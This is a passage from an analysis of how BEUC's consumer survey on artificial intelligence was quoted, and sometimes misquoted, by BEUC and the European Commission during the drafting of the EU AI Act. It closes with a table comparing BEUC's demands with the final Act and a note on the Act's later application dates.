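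The 64% and 52% who believed that companies manipulate consumers are the only survey percentages in BEUC's December 2020 factsheet, *Artificial intelligence must serve consumers, not harm them*, where they are copied correctly. BEUC expected the Commission to regulate only "high-risk" AI, but wanted basic duties of fairness and transparency for all AI, and stricter ones where the possible harm was greater. The manipulation figures are relevant because a narrow list of high-risk uses could easily miss the personalised prices and offers that BEUC gave as examples. But respondents had not chosen between a broad law and a narrow one. BEUC also asked for liability rules and better redress, without quoting a more relevant result, that 60% and 49% found it unclear who is accountable when AI causes harm.

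The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, and BEUC responded the same day. In BEUC's *EU proposal for artificial intelligence law is weak on consumer protection* (2021), the survey appears only in a footnote, which repeats that a majority see manipulation and that more than two thirds want a right to say "no". These two results correspond to two of the demands in the main text:

- The proposed ban on manipulative AI covered only physical and psychological harm. BEUC wanted it to cover financial loss as well.
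- The proposal gave consumers no right to contest an algorithmic decision or to have a human look at it. BEUC wanted both.

The second match is loose because people refuse an automated decision before it is made and contest one afterwards. A respondent could easily want one of these rights and not care about the other. BEUC also objected that most companies would check their own compliance, and it asked for a complaints procedure and collective redress (court action on behalf of many consumers at once). The footnote contains no figures on these points.

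BEUC set out its full position in *Regulating AI to Protect the Consumer*, published on 7 October 2021. In the introduction, BEUC called the survey "EU-wide", although the survey covered nine of the 27 member countries. Those nine have about three quarters of the EU's population, so the description is less misleading than the number of countries suggests. But Poland was the only one of the nine that had joined the EU since 2004, and the survey provides almost no information about the rest of central and eastern Europe.

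A highlighted box in the same introduction contains a more serious error. According to the box, 64% of respondents in the four-country group and 52% in the five-country group agreed that companies use AI to manipulate consumer decisions "and abuse personal data". The survey covered data abuse in a separate statement, with which 60% and 45% agreed. It said that AI will lead to more abuse, not that companies are committing it. At most 60% and 45% could therefore have agreed with both statements, so the box reports a majority in the five-country group where there was only a minority. The share could have been as low as 24% in the four-country group and, in theory, zero in the five-country group.

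When BEUC argued in detail for a ban on manipulation that causes economic harm, it used examples rather than the survey, and these explain the gap in the proposal better than survey percentages would. Insurers can raise prices for loyal customers who seem unlikely to switch, and energy suppliers can use smart meter data to charge a household more at the times when it usually needs the most electricity.

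The last of the five documents is BEUC's *Protecting consumers from the risks of AI* (April 2022), a web page that introduces a checklist for lawmakers. BEUC wrote that "the majority of consumers" fear both manipulation and further abuse of their data. For data abuse, the two groups together come to almost exactly 50%, so the published figures are not precise enough to show whether it was a majority. BEUC also wrote, correctly, that more than half had low trust in the authorities. It added that people who feel unprotected may deal only with the big tech companies they already know, which would hurt small innovators, but the published survey results don't cover this.

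Some of the changes in wording made consumers sound more optimistic. In the report, 91% thought it would be *useful* if machines predicted traffic accidents. In the press release, BEUC wrote that consumers "expect" such services to help, and by April 2021 that they "see the potential" for the predictions. These phrases suggest confidence in the technology, but a person can want accident warnings without believing that anyone can provide them. BEUC returned to "useful" in October 2021.

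BEUC did not use the survey's most radical result in its press release, factsheet or April reaction. In that result, 66% of respondents agreed that AI "can be hazardous and should be banned", which Global Government Forum had reported as support for banning AI. BEUC wanted regulation and some specific bans, so a figure that readers could take as hostility to AI as a whole was of little help to it.

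### Three uses in the Commission's impact assessment

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the staff document behind the AI Act proposal, describes six problems the law was meant to solve and compares ways of solving them. The survey appears three times in the description of the problems.

On page 19, the Commission wrote that between 45% and 60% of consumers believed AI would lead to more abuse of personal data, and on page 21 that between 37% and 51% expected unfair discrimination. Both pairs of numbers match BEUC's report. Each pair gives the averages of two groups of countries, one of which could answer "no opinion". Individual countries may therefore lie outside the range, although the word "between" suggests that it covers them all.

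The Commission put the first result in a box otherwise about facial recognition and similar systems in public places, on which BEUC had published no survey results. It put the second beside its own consultation on the White Paper, in which 78% of participating citizens called discrimination by AI an important or very important concern. Anyone could reply to the consultation, so it probably attracted people who already cared about the subject. The Commission also asked how important the concern was, while BEUC asked whether discrimination would happen. BEUC's lower figures are the better guide to what the general public expected.

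The third use, on pages 24 and 25, has more weight in the Commission's case. The fifth of its six problems was that mistrust would slow down AI in Europe, and its reasoning had several steps:

1. If people see AI endanger safety or infringe rights, they will be unwilling to accept it.
2. Companies with reluctant customers will invest less in AI.
3. Europe will then lose some of the economic benefit, which the consultancy McKinsey had estimated at up to €2.7 trillion in extra output by 2030.

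As evidence of mistrust, the Commission cited BEUC's finding that roughly 56% of respondents had low trust in authorities to exert effective control over AI. But that question was about the authorities, and someone who thinks regulators are weak may still use a voice assistant every day. In the same survey, 91.8% of respondents found at least one automated service useful. The Commission's argument depends on people with low trust in the authorities using AI less, and BEUC published nothing on whether they did.

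The Commission had more relevant evidence on adoption. In a survey of European companies, 65% called a lack of trust among citizens an obstacle to adopting AI, though this shows only what the companies believed about their customers.

BEUC had drawn a different conclusion from the same 56%. It wanted stronger rules and authorities to protect consumers, whether or not they bought more AI as a result. The Commission could also have used the figure as evidence for the third problem it identified, that authorities lacked the powers, staff and expertise to supervise AI. The survey question was about trust in those authorities, so the figure suggested at least that the public had noticed the problem. The Commission cited it under competitiveness instead. By the 2022 checklist, BEUC had moved some way towards the Commission's argument, making points about small innovators and about Europe leading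 the world in trustworthy AI.

### What the Commission left out

The European Commission's impact assessment does not mention BEUC's favourite result, on manipulation by companies, in its discussion of manipulation. The Commission relied there on psychological research, a Council of Europe declaration and press articles about digital assistants. It proposed to ban some manipulative systems but rejected a ban on profiling and "micro-targeting" consumers (using personal data to aim offers at individuals). In the Commission's view, data protection law, consumer law and the planned Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, already dealt with these practices.

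It gave similar reasons for leaving out two other things that consumers might have wanted:

- **Being told about automated decisions.** Large majorities in BEUC's survey wanted this. The Commission considered a duty to tell people about fully automated decisions and dropped it because the GDPR already contained one.
- **Redress.** The European Parliament had asked in October 2020 for a right to seek redress over high-risk AI. The Commission left this to a separate law on liability, planned for late 2021, and to existing rights such as the GDPR's right to challenge a fully automated decision.

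BEUC and the Commission therefore disagreed mainly about the GDPR. BEUC had argued since 2019 that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions were too narrow, while the Commission treated them as good enough to build on. The survey could not settle this, because its statement about saying "no" to automated decisions did not mention the existing right under the GDPR.

The European Commission cited the survey again in the *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) that accompanied the liability proposal of September 2022. The Commission wrote that consumers had clear concerns about who is responsible when something goes wrong, and that the survey had "concluded" that lawmakers must address these concerns so that consumers are protected and can trust AI. That was BEUC's own recommendation, printed in its report under the heading "BEUC assessment and recommendations". Respondents had not been asked about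 it. The Commission gave no percentage from the survey, so readers could not see that fewer than half of the five-country group found accountability unclear.

The survey was a minor part of the evidence this time. A behavioural study for the Commission had found that people who thought compensation less likely also trusted AI products less, and that people with less trust were less willing to use them. This kind of link was missing in 2021, but the correlation doesn't prove that better compensation rules would lead more people to use AI.

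### BEUC's demands and the final Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, after three years of negotiation. The table compares six of BEUC's demands from 2021 with the Commission's proposal and the final text.

| BEUC's demand | Proposal, 2021 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban manipulation that causes economic harm | Physical or psychological harm only | Any "significant harm" (Article 5); the preamble mentions financial interests |
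| Treat AI in insurance as high-risk | Not on the list | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance (Annex III) |
| Right to complain to an authority | No | Yes (Article 85) |
| Right to an explanation | No | Yes, for certain decisions based on high-risk AI (Article 86) |
| Right to object to a decision | No | No; the GDPR still applies |
| Collective redress | No | Yes (Article 110) |

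BEUC got at least part of what it wanted on five of the six points. It also got a wider test for manipulation, since the ban covers systems that have the *effect* of distorting someone's behaviour, even if nobody designed them to do so. But the harm must be significant, and a small surcharge for a loyal customer would probably not qualify. Car and home insurance are not on the high-risk list. The Act gives people a right to complain, but not the right to compensation that BEUC had asked for. Organisations that use listed high-risk systems to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people, which partly meets what most respondents wanted.

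None of this proves that the survey influenced the law. BEUC had made several of the demands before the fieldwork, and it had other ways of being heard, including a seat on the Commission's expert group. Other organisations and the Parliament wanted some of the same changes. The Act also matches the survey results poorly. It does not contain a right to refuse automated decisions, which large majorities in both groups supported. It does include collective redress, although BEUC published no survey result on it. The figures may have helped BEUC get a hearing, but the documents cannot show whether they changed any lawmaker's vote.

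In 2021 the Commission gave its planned AI liability law as a reason for leaving redress out of the AI Act, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement. A new Product Liability Directive, which includes software and makes some claims easier to prove, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. Someone unfairly refused a loan by an automated system still has to rely mainly on national law and the GDPR.

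The main duties for high-risk AI will also apply later than planned. They were due to apply from August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and health insurance. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027, eight years after BEUC's members surveyed consumers. It also moved the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025.
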